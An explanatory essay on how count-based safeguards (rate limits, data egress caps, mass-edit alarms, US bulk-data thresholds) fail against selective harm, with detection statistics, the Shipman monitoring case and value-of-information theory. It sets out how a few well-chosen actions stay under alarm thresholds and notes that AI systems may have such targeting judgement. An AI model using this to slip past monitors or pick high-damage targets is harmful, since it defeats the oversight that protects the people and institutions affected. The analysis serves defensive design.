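# Selective harm by AI systems and the safeguards that count actions

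## Selective harm and the safeguards that count actions

A count-based safeguard is a limit or an alarm that responds to the number, rate or variety of actions, whatever each one does. Email providers use such safeguards against spam, and employers use them against staff who copy the customer database in their last week. AI companies use them too, as do organisations that let AI systems work on their files. Selective harm is harm done through a few actions chosen because they matter most, and either an AI system acting by itself or a person working with one could do it. Count-based safeguards all rest on the assumption that serious harm requires actions that are numerous, rapid or varied, which doesn't hold for selective harm.

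In a hypothetical archive, staff and the software agents that work for them edit an average of 10,000 records on an ordinary day, with a standard deviation of 100, so about two days in three fall between 9,900 and 10,100. About 99% of the edits are routine, such as a corrected spelling or a new shelf number. About 1%, or a hundred a day, change important records. About one edit a day changes a critical record, such as a land title or the only proof of somebody's citizenship, where a false entry could ruin a person before anyone noticed it. An alarm sounds when the day's edits reach 10,300, which is three standard deviations above the average and almost never happens on an ordinary day.

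One night an intruder makes 400 careless edits, changing whatever comes up. On an average day they bring the total to 10,400 and the alarm sounds. On another night a different intruder makes four edits, all to critical records. The total comes to 10,004 and nothing happens. (A quiet day could hide the 400. Almost no day would expose the four.)

Suppose the careless edits fall across the archive in the same proportions as ordinary ones. Then about 396 of them are routine, about four touch important records, and the expected number that touch a critical record is 0.04. The intruder reached a hundred times as many critical records with only four edits, a hundredth of the careless total. It would take about 40,000 careless edits to reach four critical records, as many edits as the whole archive receives in four days.

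The 400 edits are a case of bulk harm, which is harm done through many similar actions with little choice among targets. There is no sharp line between selective and bulk harm, and a single attack can contain both. Unlike the careless intruder, the one who made four edits had targeting judgement, which is the ability to rank possible actions by how much each would change the outcome. The intruder need not know how much a forged land title would harm its owner, only that it would do more harm than a wrong shelf number, and where the land titles are. A clerk with thirty years in the building knows this, unlike a burglar. An AI system that can read the whole catalogue in an afternoon might know it too, but experiments are needed to find out whether present models do.

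Two rates describe how well a safeguard works. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The archive's alarm flags a whole day rather than individual edits. When the careless intruder sets it off, the staff know only that something is wrong among 10,400 edits. If they treat all of them as suspect, they catch all 400 bad edits but also hold up 10,000 good ones, so both rates for that day are 100 percent. Detectors that check single requests instead stop particular pieces of honest work by mistake. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it conceded that harmless requests would sometimes set off its safeguards, the news site CyberScoop reported in June 2026.

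A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something harmful, not whether it would. An evaluator might give a model the archive's catalogue and ask which four records a forger should change to do the most damage. A perfect answer would show that the model can judge targets well, but not that it would ever be willing to forge anything. Developers report on capability and willingness separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, and reports as a separate finding that it shows no new worrying traits in its alignment, meaning roughly how far a model's conduct fits what its makers intend. The model's willingness matters less when the person using it already intends harm, because that person needs only the list of four records.

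### What the counters count

Total harm is the number of actions multiplied by the average harm of each. Count-based safeguards limit the number of actions and rely on an untested assumption about the average harm. They differ in what they count, over what period, and in how well justified that assumption is.

A request rate limit caps how many requests, or how much computing, one account may use in a minute, an hour or a week. Using it as a safeguard assumes that every request carries about the same small risk. Providers often set these limits to share out scarce computing power, and any safety benefit is a by-product. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's help article *Cyber Verification Program* describes one such limit. On two of the company's subscriptions, its Mythos and Fable models together may take up to half of a customer's weekly usage, after which the customer can continue with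 paid credits. A limit that customers can lift by paying is a form of rationing and should not be credited with stopping anyone determined.

Rate limits also serve as a penalty. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to "throttle, suspend, or terminate" the access of customers who break the rules. Throttling punishes a customer who needs ten thousand answers but hardly affects one who needs four.

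The Cyber Verification Program also counts people. It lets vetted security professionals use Anthropic's models for work that the company's safeguards would otherwise block, such as authorised attacks on their own employer's systems. An organisation may grant the middle level of access to up to 75 people and the highest level, which covers testing of power grids and flight systems, to up to 25. In the company's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses that access in every workspace until it is back within it. The count runs continuously. It is based on the assumption that risk grows with the number of people who have access to a powerful tool. That is reasonable, but the count would not change if one of the 25 accounts were misused.

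Caps on outgoing data count bytes over time. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections lists "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the company's network. They help to protect the model weights, the very large files of numbers that make up a trained model. The company's announcement, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, says that slowing the data's exit can "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". An attacker who has broken deep into the network still has to get the file out, and Anthropic expects the limits to be low enough that this would be very difficult to do before somebody notices. In a hypothetical case, a one-terabyte file leaving at one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days.

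Counting works best in cases like this one, where what a thief wants is large. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the purpose of the cap was to keep anyone from stealing the entire weights. The same cap would not protect a confidential 20-kilobyte memo, which would take a fiftieth of a second to transfer.

Alarms for mass deletion or mass download count the files or records that one account removes or copies, typically over minutes or hours, and compare the total with a fixed number or with the account's usual activity. The assumption is that theft or sabotage involves many files at once, while honest work seldom does. The archive's alarm works the same way but counts edits per day.

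The same assumption appears in safeguards that involve no arithmetic. By June 2026, Anthropic had fitted its most capable models with real-time checks that block forbidden activity "at the request level". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives ransomware development and mass data exfiltration (taking data out of a system without permission) as examples. According to Anthropic's help article *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, as of July 2026, the company blocks both activities by default and does not unblock them even for verified security professionals. The period here is a single request or exchange. Anthropic's system card for the later model Fable 5.1 likewise describes safeguards that block risky exchanges.

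So software judges what each request asks for, and nothing keeps a count. Quantity still matters, though, because the help article uses the word "mass" without attaching a number to it. On the wording alone, a request to copy out four critical files is not mass exfiltration. Other rules might well stop it, since the same safeguards block the exploitation of software vulnerabilities by default and allow it only for approved users. When Anthropic rewrote the article in October 2026, it removed exfiltration from the examples, and the list of things forbidden to everyone now begins with "mass destruction of data or devices". The new list also forbids any request with stated malicious intent, however small, though a careful intruder is unlikely to state any.

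Anthropic's usage policy also uses both kinds of rule. It bans automated tools designed to compromise "multiple systems at scale" without authorisation. A separate item bans bypassing security controls without authorisation and does not mention scale.

Other scores count the variety of an attacker's methods. MITRE ATT&CK is a widely used public catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques, and an analyst can map everything an attacker did onto it and count the distinct techniques. The count covers the whole period for which the analyst has records of the attacker. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) lists this count among the signs by which security teams have traditionally judged how dangerous an attacker is. The reasoning is that a wide range of techniques takes skill and money, and that attackers with skill and money do more damage.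 AI weakens the first step because a model can supply the techniques. In a study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that the number of techniques was only a weak sign of risk. Both intruders in the archive used one technique, editing a record, so they would get the same score.

### The US rule on bulk personal data

Transaction thresholds apply counting to commerce by exempting deals below a certain size. The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), codified at 28 CFR part 202, shows in unusual detail how lawmakers set such thresholds and where they abandoned them. It carries out an executive order of February 2024. The rule prohibits or restricts deals that would give a "country of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela), or people and companies tied to one, access to Americans'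 sensitive data. It covers data sales and similar trades, vendor contracts, employment and investment. For most kinds of data, the rule applies only to bulk amounts, which it defines by number.

| Kind of data | Counts as bulk when it covers |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | more than 100 US persons |
| Other "human 'omic" data, such as large-scale protein or RNA analyses | more than 1,000 US persons |
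| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans | more than 1,000 US persons |
| Precise geolocation data | more than 1,000 US devices |
| Personal health data | more than 10,000 US persons |
| Personal financial data | more than 10,000 US persons |
| Covered personal identifiers, such as a name linked to a Social Security number | more than 100,000 US persons |
| A combination of these | the lowest threshold among the kinds it contains |

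The count includes all covered deals between the same American and foreign parties over the preceding 12 months. A seller therefore cannot lower the count by splitting one large sale into a dozen small ones, as it could if the count reset every night. Removing names does not lower it either, because anonymised and even encrypted data count in full.

The thresholds contain some judgement about consequences. They treat a hundred genomes as equivalent to a hundred thousand sets of personal identifiers, which amounts to an official estimate that a genome is about a thousand times as sensitive. Within each kind of data, though, every person counts equally, so a retired baker's health record uses up as much of the allowance as that of an officer with access to nuclear weapons.

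The rule has no volume threshold for people like that officer, because it covers "government-related data" in any amount. This data falls into two categories. The first is precise geolocation data from within areas on an official list, which may include military installations and the workplaces of federal staff in national security posts. The second is sensitive personal data that a party to the deal markets as linked or linkable to current or recent former government employees or contractors, or to former senior officials, expressly including those of the military and the intelligence agencies. A set of records offered as "military personnel who like to read" falls under the rule even if it contains only one name.

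This is a consequence-based safeguard, a limit triggered by what a single action would do or what it touches, and it is part of the same regulation as the counts. It requires someone to draw up the list of places and keep it current, and where no list exists, the rule depends on the seller's label. If records of the same soldiers are sold with no mention of the army and come from places not on the list, the ordinary thresholds apply.

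One example the Department of Justice gives to justify the exception is an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*. Its reporters bought advertising data on phones in Germany and looked for signals from military bases. At Büchel Air Base, where the United States reportedly keeps up to 15 nuclear weapons, they found 38,474 location signals from up to 189 devices. Taken alone, 189 devices would fall far short of the 1,000 at which geolocation data becomes bulk. The reporters could use the data on the bases to map entrances and exits and follow staff on their routines outside.

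However, the same episode can also support the thresholds, because the reporters found the interesting phones by searching a great mass of data. The purchased data also included signals from up to 1,257 devices at the Grafenwöhr training area and from nearly 2,000 at Ramstein Air Base. In *Closing the Front Door*, Licata (2026) argues more generally that the danger lies "precisely in the bulk, combined, population-scale dataset" and much less in any single record, because cross-referenced records reveal units, installations and command relationships that no one file contains. Lee Licata helped to run the programme at the Justice Department and has a stake in its survival, but the argument does not depend on his authority. His best example is a 2023 Duke University study in which researchers posed as foreign buyers. They bought data on nearly 30,000 service members and another 5,000 of their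 friends and relatives for between 12 and 32 cents a record, and could then filter for those who lived near Fort Bragg or Quantico.

In cases like these, bulk collection comes before selection. A buyer who does not yet know whom to target has to gather data widely to find out, so a cap on gathering also hinders selective harm later. AI plays its part in the selection. The Department cites a 2020 assessment by the US National Intelligence Council that such data, together with AI-driven analysis, would let China automate the identification of people abroad to target with propaganda or censorship. As AI gets better at finding targets in bulk data, there is more reason to count what buyers collect. This reasoning does not hold when the buyer already knows whom to target.

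The thresholds are current law. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and further duties on audits and reporting followed in October. A correcting amendment, which the Department of Justice's *Data Security* page lists for April 2025, did not change the figures. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online code, still listed both definitions in July 2026 under *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. However, Licata writes that the programme "has largely remained inert" since April 2025, and that the administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 contains no money for it. The regulation is therefore good evidence of how careful officials thought about volume and consequence, but it does not yet show how many harmful deals a volume threshold catches.

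### What counting does well

Counting actions is still worth doing despite the four edits, partly because it is simple to run. The archive's alarm needs only one number a day and a comparison. Judging what actions mean, and who may take them, requires a much more elaborate system. For example, a penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems at their request, has to provide accreditations, redacted reports or similar proof before Anthropic will let it use the models freely for that work. Anthropic aims to decide such applications in two weeks, but in October 2026 it was taking longer because of high demand. It warns that even approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

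A counter also works when nobody knows the actor's intentions. It raises the same alarm whether 400 extra edits come from an outsider with a stolen password, a clerk with a grudge or a software agent with a bug. Nobody has to decide whether to believe an explanation, which is useful with AI systems because they can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

An agent with a bug can cause harm without any attacker, and it deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose the archive asks an AI agent to correct the dates in one collection, and the agent misreads the instruction and begins to rewrite the dates in all of them. Each edit is a routine change to a routine record, so a reviewer who saw any one of them would probably approve it. Only the number of edits is unusual. A safeguard that looks at what each action touches would therefore miss the mistake, but a crude daily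 total would catch it.

Counting actions stops both bulk attacks and accidents because both need many actions. An attacker who knows about the limit can respond only by doing less or by choosing targets better, and most attackers can't choose better. With the alarm set at 10,300 edits, an intruder on an average day can make a little under 300 without triggering it. If the intruder chooses records carelessly, there is about a 3% chance that those edits will touch even one critical record. This protection lasts as long as the intruder doesn't know which records are critical. Someone who could rank the records by importance could use the same 300 edits to make about as many changes to critical records as the archive's own staff make in ten months.

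## The statistics of finding a few harmful actions among many

The chance that the archive's alarm sounds depends on how far the day's expected total is from the threshold of 10,300. If ordinary totals follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 100, a standard table gives that chance. The careless intruder's 400 edits raise the expected total to 10,400, one standard deviation above the threshold, so the alarm sounds about 84% of the time. Twenty extra edits raise it to only 10,020, which is 2.8 standard deviations below the threshold, so the alarm sounds about 0.26% of the time. On a harmless day the chance is 0.13%, or about one false alarm every two years.

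| Extra edits in one day | Chance that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.15% |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 16% |
| 300 | 50% |
| 400 | 84% |

Twenty bad edits in a day roughly double the chance of an alarm, but the staff still miss about 997 of every 1,000 such days. Lowering the alarm threshold to 10,200 would hardly help, because the alarm would then sound on 3.6% of days with 20 bad edits and on 2.3% of harmless days, or about eight false alarms a year.

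### The square-root rule

The standard deviation of 100 follows from the average of 10,000 if the edits arrive independently of one another. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, adds up across independent events, and for a count of many such events it is about equal to the average count, as in a Poisson distribution. A count that averages N therefore has a standard deviation of about √N, which is 100 when N is 10,000. Adding k extra actions raises the total by k/√N standard deviations, so extra actions are detectable from the total only when k is comparable to √N. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average catches half the cases when k reaches 3√N.

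For a system that takes 100 actions a day, 3√N is 30 actions, or 30% of the traffic. For 10,000 actions it is 300, or 3%, and for a million it is 3,000, or 0.3%. So an alarm on a busier system looks more sensitive as a percentage of traffic but lets more harmful actions through. If the archive used software agents to do a hundred times as much routine editing, ten times as many bad edits could pass unnoticed, even though the archive would hold no more land titles than before.

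A standard deviation that grows only with the square root of N is also the best case, because real workloads rise on Mondays and before deadlines, and these swings affect all the edits together. Suppose they make the archive's expected workload vary by 5% from day to day. That adds a standard deviation of 500 to the original 100, for a combined standard deviation of about 510. An alarm set at three standard deviations now needs about 1,530 extra edits to have an even chance of sounding. This variation grows in proportion to N, so it doesn't shrink even as a percentage of the workload when the archive is busier.

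The same arithmetic applies to doctors' death counts. In early 2000 an English court convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor, of murdering 15 of his patients, and there was pressure to monitor the death rates of every family doctor. Shipman had about 3,600 patients. At the national death rate of 1.1% a year, about 40 of them would be expected to die, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. Frankel, Sterne and Davey Smith (2000), in *Mortality variations as a measure of general practitioner performance*, used a 99% confidence interval and found that a yearly count could be 18 deaths above the average, or nearly three standard deviations, without standing out. In larger practices the figure was 30 to 40.

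### What longer observation adds

Over T days, the archive's normal total grows in proportion to T, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √T. Bad edits made at a steady rate also add up in proportion to T, so they eventually exceed the random variation. If an intruder makes 20 extra edits a day, the running total rises by 20T, against a standard deviation of 100√T. The increase reaches three standard deviations after 225 days, when the intruder has made 4,500 edits. Even then, the running total has only an even chance of being more than three standard deviations above normal.

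The time to detection varies with the inverse square of the daily rate. At forty extra edits a day, detection takes about 56 days, by which time there have been 2,250 extra edits. At four a day, it takes 5,625 days, more than fifteen years, and the total reaches 22,500. For selective harm, the number of edits made before detection matters more than the date, and that number is largest when the daily rate is lowest.

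The calculation also assumes an almost perfect estimate of the archive's normal average. Twenty edits in 10,000 are 0.2% of the workload. If a clerk's longer hours increased honest work by 0.2%, the running total would drift in the same way, and counting for longer would not show whether the clerk or the intruder had caused it.

Longer observation does not help detect an intruder who comes only once. The four edits forged in one night equal 0.04 standard deviations of that day's total. Over 225 days, the standard deviation of the running total grows from 100 edits to 1,500, while the number of forged edits stays at four.

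### Judging each edit separately

The archive could instead install a detector that flags individual edits as suspicious. Suppose it catches 60% of harmful edits and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a day with 10,000 harmless edits and one harmful edit, it would raise an average of ten false alarms and 0.6 correct ones, so only about 6% of its alarms (0.6 out of 10.6) would be correct.

Improving the catch rate barely changes the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a detector caught every harmful edit, only one in eleven of its alarms would be correct. The false-positive rate matters far more because it applies to 10,000 harmless edits, while the catch rate applies to one harmful edit. For half the alarms to be correct at a 60% catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.006%, or about one in 17,000 harmless edits.

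This is the base-rate problem, which Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made a standard argument in computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare its target is. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen users. Each day it writes a million audit records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records contain evidence of an intrusion.

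With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 and a perfect catch rate, about 66% of alarms are true. If the catch rate falls to 70%, 58% are still true. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with a perfect catch rate. Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so this higher rate would produce a hundred false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

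Whether that is tolerable depends on the people who answer the alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security and drew on research in the control rooms of power stations, paper mills and ships, which seemed to show that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. That evidence is indirect, and how much work the alarms create also matters. One archivist might need an hour a day to check ten or eleven flagged edits, and the archive would catch 60% of forged land titles, whereas checking the daily total catches practically none. The detector is worth using for the archive even though only 6% of its alarms are real. A company whose AI models answer a hundred million requests a day would get 100,000 false alarms a day from the same detector, and would need either a far lower false-positive rate or software to do the checking.

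Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers produce more records, while intrusions may not increase as quickly. Software agents have the same effect when they multiply routine actions.

A partial remedy is to act on patterns of alarms rather than on every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The archive's staff might wait until an account has drawn two flags in a day. Suppose that 100 accounts make 100 harmless edits each and that one intruder's account makes four harmful ones. The intruder's account would draw at least two flags about 82% of the time, as would an average of 0.46 innocent accounts a day. About 64% of the accounts flagged at least twice would be the intruder's, whereas only 19% of individual flags that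 day would be correct. These figures assume that false flags fall at random, which they probably would not. A clerk who spends a day correcting land titles after a court ruling could draw a dozen.

### Rare harm with faint signs

A flag reduces a detector's score to a yes or a no. The full set of scores holds more information, and statisticians have worked out how much. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies a model in which each of N observations has a score. If the observations are the archive's edits, then in the model the scores of harmless edits follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A share N^(-β) of the edits is harmful, and their scores have the same spread but a higher average, √(2r log N), where log is the natural logarithm.

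The larger the exponent β, the rarer harmful edits are. Among 10,000 edits, β = 1/2 means 100 harmful ones and β = 3/4 means ten. The parameter r measures how much each harmful edit stands out. The highest of N harmless scores tends to lie near √(2 log N), which is about 4.3 when N = 10,000, and r = 1 puts a typical harmful edit at about that level. If r is below 1, a typical harmful edit looks less suspicious than the most suspicious harmless one.

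The question is whether a day's edits include any harmful ones at all, and finding out which ones they are can be harder still. The statistician Yuri Ingster had found the line, called the detection boundary, between cases where this question has a reliable answer and cases where it has none. In Donoho and Jin's notation, detection is possible when

- r is greater than β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4;
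- r is greater than (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

Above the boundary, the best test's chances of a false alarm and of a miss both shrink towards zero as N grows. Below it, the two chances add up to one in the limit, which is no better than tossing a coin. For a day of 10,000 edits, the formulas give roughly the following results.

| Harmful edits | β | Average score needed for detection |
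|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 2.6 |

Adding up the scores works when the harmful edits outnumber √N, meaning that β is below 1/2. By the square-root rule, the threshold for the archive is 100 harmful edits. With fewer than that, adding up the scores fails. Donoho and Jin proved this for Fisher's method, a classic way of combining the evidence from many tests, when the harmful scores average no more than √(2 log N).

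Testing only the highest score works when the harmful edits are very few but conspicuous. When β is at least 3/4, which in the archive means ten or fewer harmful edits, this test detects everything that any test could. When β is between 1/2 and 3/4, it misses some detectable cases, because the evidence is a surplus of fairly high scores, none of them remarkable alone. Below the detection boundary, no test works, even one given the exact values of β and r.

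Higher criticism is a method for finding such a surplus. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist, proud of 11 significant results out of 250 tests at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin's version makes Tukey's comparison at every level α up to some limit. It calculates

√N × (share of results significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

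and keeps the largest value. Each value is the surplus in standard deviations. In the limit, this method succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary without knowing how rare or how strong the harmful scores are.

One of Donoho and Jin's simulations shows why this helps. They drew a million scores and replaced 1,000 of them with scores that averaged 2.04. The sum of all the scores would shift by about two standard deviations, which is easy to dismiss. But only about 1,350 scores would exceed 3 by chance, give or take 37, and the replacements add about 166 more, a surplus of about 4.5 standard deviations.

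These results need care in practice because they hold in the limit of many observations, and near the boundary the number required is huge. In one case Donoho and Jin calculated, with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, the expected signal was still below the noise benchmark at ten billion observations. The theory also assumes that the scores are independent and that the defender knows exactly how harmless scores behave in the far tail. If 1.6 in a thousand harmless scores exceeded 3, rather than the assumed 1.35 in a thousand, the million scores would contain a surplus of 250 above 3 with no harm present.

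A bare count of edits gives every edit the same score, so r is zero and four harmful edits lie far below the boundary. Only more information about each edit can raise them above it. The archive's detector provides such information, and its 60% catch rate and 0.1% false-positive rate correspond to an average score of about 3.3 for harmful edits, above the 2.6 that four edits need in theory. With only 10,000 edits, detection is less reliable in practice. A test on the day's highest score, set to give one false alarm every 20 days, would raise an alarm on about half the days with four harmful edits. A single harmful edit would need an average score of about 4.3, which this detector doesn't reach.

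The detector also makes counting more useful. On a harmless day the archive averages ten flags, with a standard deviation of about three. Twenty harmful edits add 12 more, an increase of 3.8 standard deviations, but they raise the total number of edits by only 0.2 standard deviations. Counting flags works better because it leaves out nearly all the harmless edits, and a separate count of edits to important records would work on the same principle.

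### Sequential tests and the Shipman case

The staff of the archive would check the running total as it grew rather than wait 225 days to look at it. But if they compare the total with a three-standard-deviation line every day for long enough, it will eventually cross the line by chance alone.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses, for instance that the archive has no intruder and that an intruder makes 20 edits a day. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) sets out the steps. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of all the data so far under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first, and takes the logarithm. If the result is above an upper boundary, the tester stops and accepts the second hypothesis. If it is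 below a lower boundary, the tester stops and accepts the first. Otherwise, the tester collects another observation.

The boundaries depend only on the errors the tester will accept. The upper one is approximately the logarithm of (1 − chance of a miss) / (chance of a false alarm). If both chances are 1%, the boundaries are about +4.6 and −4.6. Among all tests with errors no larger, this one needs the fewest observations on average. For 20 extra edits a day, it would expose the intruder after about 225 days on average, while a test of fixed length with the same error rates would need about 540. (The match with the earlier 225 days is a coincidence, since that figure came with a 50% chance of a miss.)

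*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the method to medical records, including those of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. The test for whether a doctor's patients die at twice the expected rate multiplies the number of deaths so far by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and subtracts the number expected. The result tends to fall if patients die at the expected rate. If the death rate has doubled, the result rises by about 0.39 on average for each expected death, so it reaches 4.6 after about 24 deaths, when 12 were expected.

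The expected number is risk-adjusted because a doctor with many elderly patients will sign more death certificates than one with young families, so a raw count would mostly measure age. In a 2001 report, Richard Baker compared the number of certificates Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or in the practice with the number expected from other local doctors. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that the estimated excess among patients aged 65 and over had reached 175 women and 49 men by 1998. The public inquiry into the murders later examined individual deaths and confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the age group.

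Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that, with reasonable boundaries, the test could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. The police arrested him in 1998, so the choice of which deaths to count and which doctors to compare him with made the difference between thirteen years of warning and one. The same test could have raised an alarm about heart operations on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary after a national register of heart surgery came out in 1991. It found no significant deviation among a team of heart surgeons in London, which is some reassurance that it does not raise an alarm about everyone.

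Shipman's murders were selective. He chose mostly older women and often killed them in their own homes, where a death surprised few people. Each death looked ordinary, and there were few murders in any one year. Counting deaths could still expose them because deaths at home among one doctor's older patients are a small category and he kept killing for more than twenty years.

Frankel and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2000. They thought routine monitoring would have been of limited benefit and would create "a statistical cacophony of false positive suspicion". Much of the disagreement comes from how many years of data are considered together. Their calculation took each year separately, though they allowed that repeated high figures below the threshold could, with extra effort, receive more attention. *Could maths have caught Shipman*, in the mathematics magazine Plus,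 reports that Shipman had around ten excess deaths a year in the early 1990s, 1.7 standard deviations above normal. An alarm set at three standard deviations would need three or four such years together, because the excess, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of time. By 1998 the excess was nearly 40 deaths a year, or 6.6 standard deviations, which would have triggered the alarm in a single year.

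Frankel and colleagues made a stronger case about false alarms. If health officials applied a test with a 1% false-alarm rate to 27,000 innocent doctors, roughly the number of family doctors in England and Wales, they should expect it to flag 270 of them. In theory, a stricter boundary solves this. With a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm for each doctor, the test would flag hardly any innocent doctors, and it would need about 36 excess deaths instead of 12.

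False alarms can come from unrecorded differences between patients as well as from chance. Spiegelhalter and Best report that a team at Imperial College London tested monitoring on the records of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Yearly death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors, even after adjustment for patients' ages. The team allowed for extra variation to cover differences between patients that the data did not record, and took the number of doctors into account when choosing the alarm threshold. It used the cumulative sum chart, a method closely related to Wald's test. The chart never falls below zero, so a doctor cannot build up credit in good years to offset bad years later.

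Shipman was one of 12 doctors among the 1,009 who crossed the threshold. A large share of the other 11 doctors' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. One correct alarm in twelve is about 8%, close to the archive's 6%. If the same share of all 27,000 doctors had crossed the threshold, investigators would have had about 300 innocent doctors to look into. That is feasible over seven years if the first step is a discreet check for care homes. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using the charts for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in stages. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into the deaths of babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital, estimates that this system would have drawn attention to Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, though the signal alone would not have shown that he was a murderer.

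The 1985 date was theoretical, since nobody had data on individual doctors' death rates at the time, and the records the Imperial team needed went back only to 1993. An alarm in 1985 would also have come too late for many of Shipman's victims. The inquiry counted 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, and the woman he killed in January 1986, just after the test could have raised an alarm, was the 65th. The test would not have flagged a doctor who murdered one patient, or three.

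Health officials later used the method to monitor hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes how a team at Imperial College has, since 2007, run monthly cumulative sum charts on 122 diagnoses and procedures at England's general hospitals. The team assesses each alert before sending it to the hospital concerned. Soon after the system started, its alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care. Those failings affected many patients whom nobody had singled out, so they were closer to bulk harm than to what Shipman did.

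## When choosing targets pays: value of information and concentrated value

The intruder who forged four critical records had to know which ones were critical. Finding out takes work, and an attacker with little time might do better to edit more records without checking. Decision theory's measure for this choice is the value of information, or how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn a fact first. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) worked out the formulas. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) applied the idea to a builder who wonders what it would be worth to learn the lowest rival bid for a contract.

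### Four pumps

Suppose a waterworks has four pumps, exactly one of which will fail this winter, and there is time to replace only one. Replacing the right pump saves 100, and replacing any other saves nothing. If the engineer thinks all four are equally likely to fail, a blind choice saves 25 on average. Knowing which pump would fail would raise that to 100, so perfect information is worth 75, and no inspection can be worth more.

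In general,

value of perfect information = E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

where θ is the unknown fact (which pump will fail), a is the action, u is the payoff, and E is an average over everything θ might be, weighted by probability. The two terms differ only in their order. In the first, the engineer learns the fact and then picks the best action. In the second, the engineer has to pick before knowing.

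Most real inspections give only partial information. Suppose a test costing 10 shows whether the faulty pump is in the east pair or the west pair. The engineer then has an even chance of replacing the right one, which is worth 50. The test is therefore worth 25, and the net gain after paying for it is 15. If z stands for the result of the test,

value of a test = E_z[maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | z]] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

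and the net gain is this value minus the cost of the test. The subtraction makes sense only if the payoff and the cost are in the same unit and simply add up, an assumption that Raiffa and Schlaifer make explicit.

An unreliable test is worth less. If this one pointed to the wrong pair 30% of the time, an engineer who followed it would replace the right pump 35% of the time, and the test would be worth 10, which is what it costs.

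The value of information also depends on what the engineer already believes. Suppose one old pump has an 85% chance of being faulty and the other three have 5% each. Replacing the old pump without testing is worth 85, so perfect information adds only 15. The test that separates the pairs adds 5, half its cost. Raiffa and Schlaifer stress that the decision whether to investigate depends critically on such initial beliefs. Likewise, the archive's catalogue would be worth much more to a burglar than to a clerk who has worked in the building for thirty years and would gain very little from it.

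The formulas start from a list of options that someone has to draw up, a step Raiffa and Schlaifer call "purely intuitive". The engineer had four pumps in mind from the beginning, but a forger must first think of forging land titles. Thinking of the options is also part of targeting judgement, and the theory doesn't measure it.

### How concentrated value has to be

If all four pumps were going to fail and each replacement saved 25, information about them would be worth nothing, because any choice would save 25. Choosing among items helps only when they differ in value. How much it helps depends on concentration, the share of all possible harm or value that lies in the few largest items.

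The Pareto distribution, a common model of wealth, makes this exact. The share of items worth more than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so a smaller α means greater inequality. When α is above 1, the top fraction p of items holds

p^(1 − 1/α)

of the total. To see why, take the cut-off that leaves a fraction p of the items above it. It lies at p^(−1/α) times the smallest value. In a Pareto distribution the items above any cut-off average a fixed multiple of that cut-off, so the top items are worth p^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying by p, their share of the items, gives the formula.

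| α | Held by the top 20% | Held by the top 1% | Held by the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 10% |
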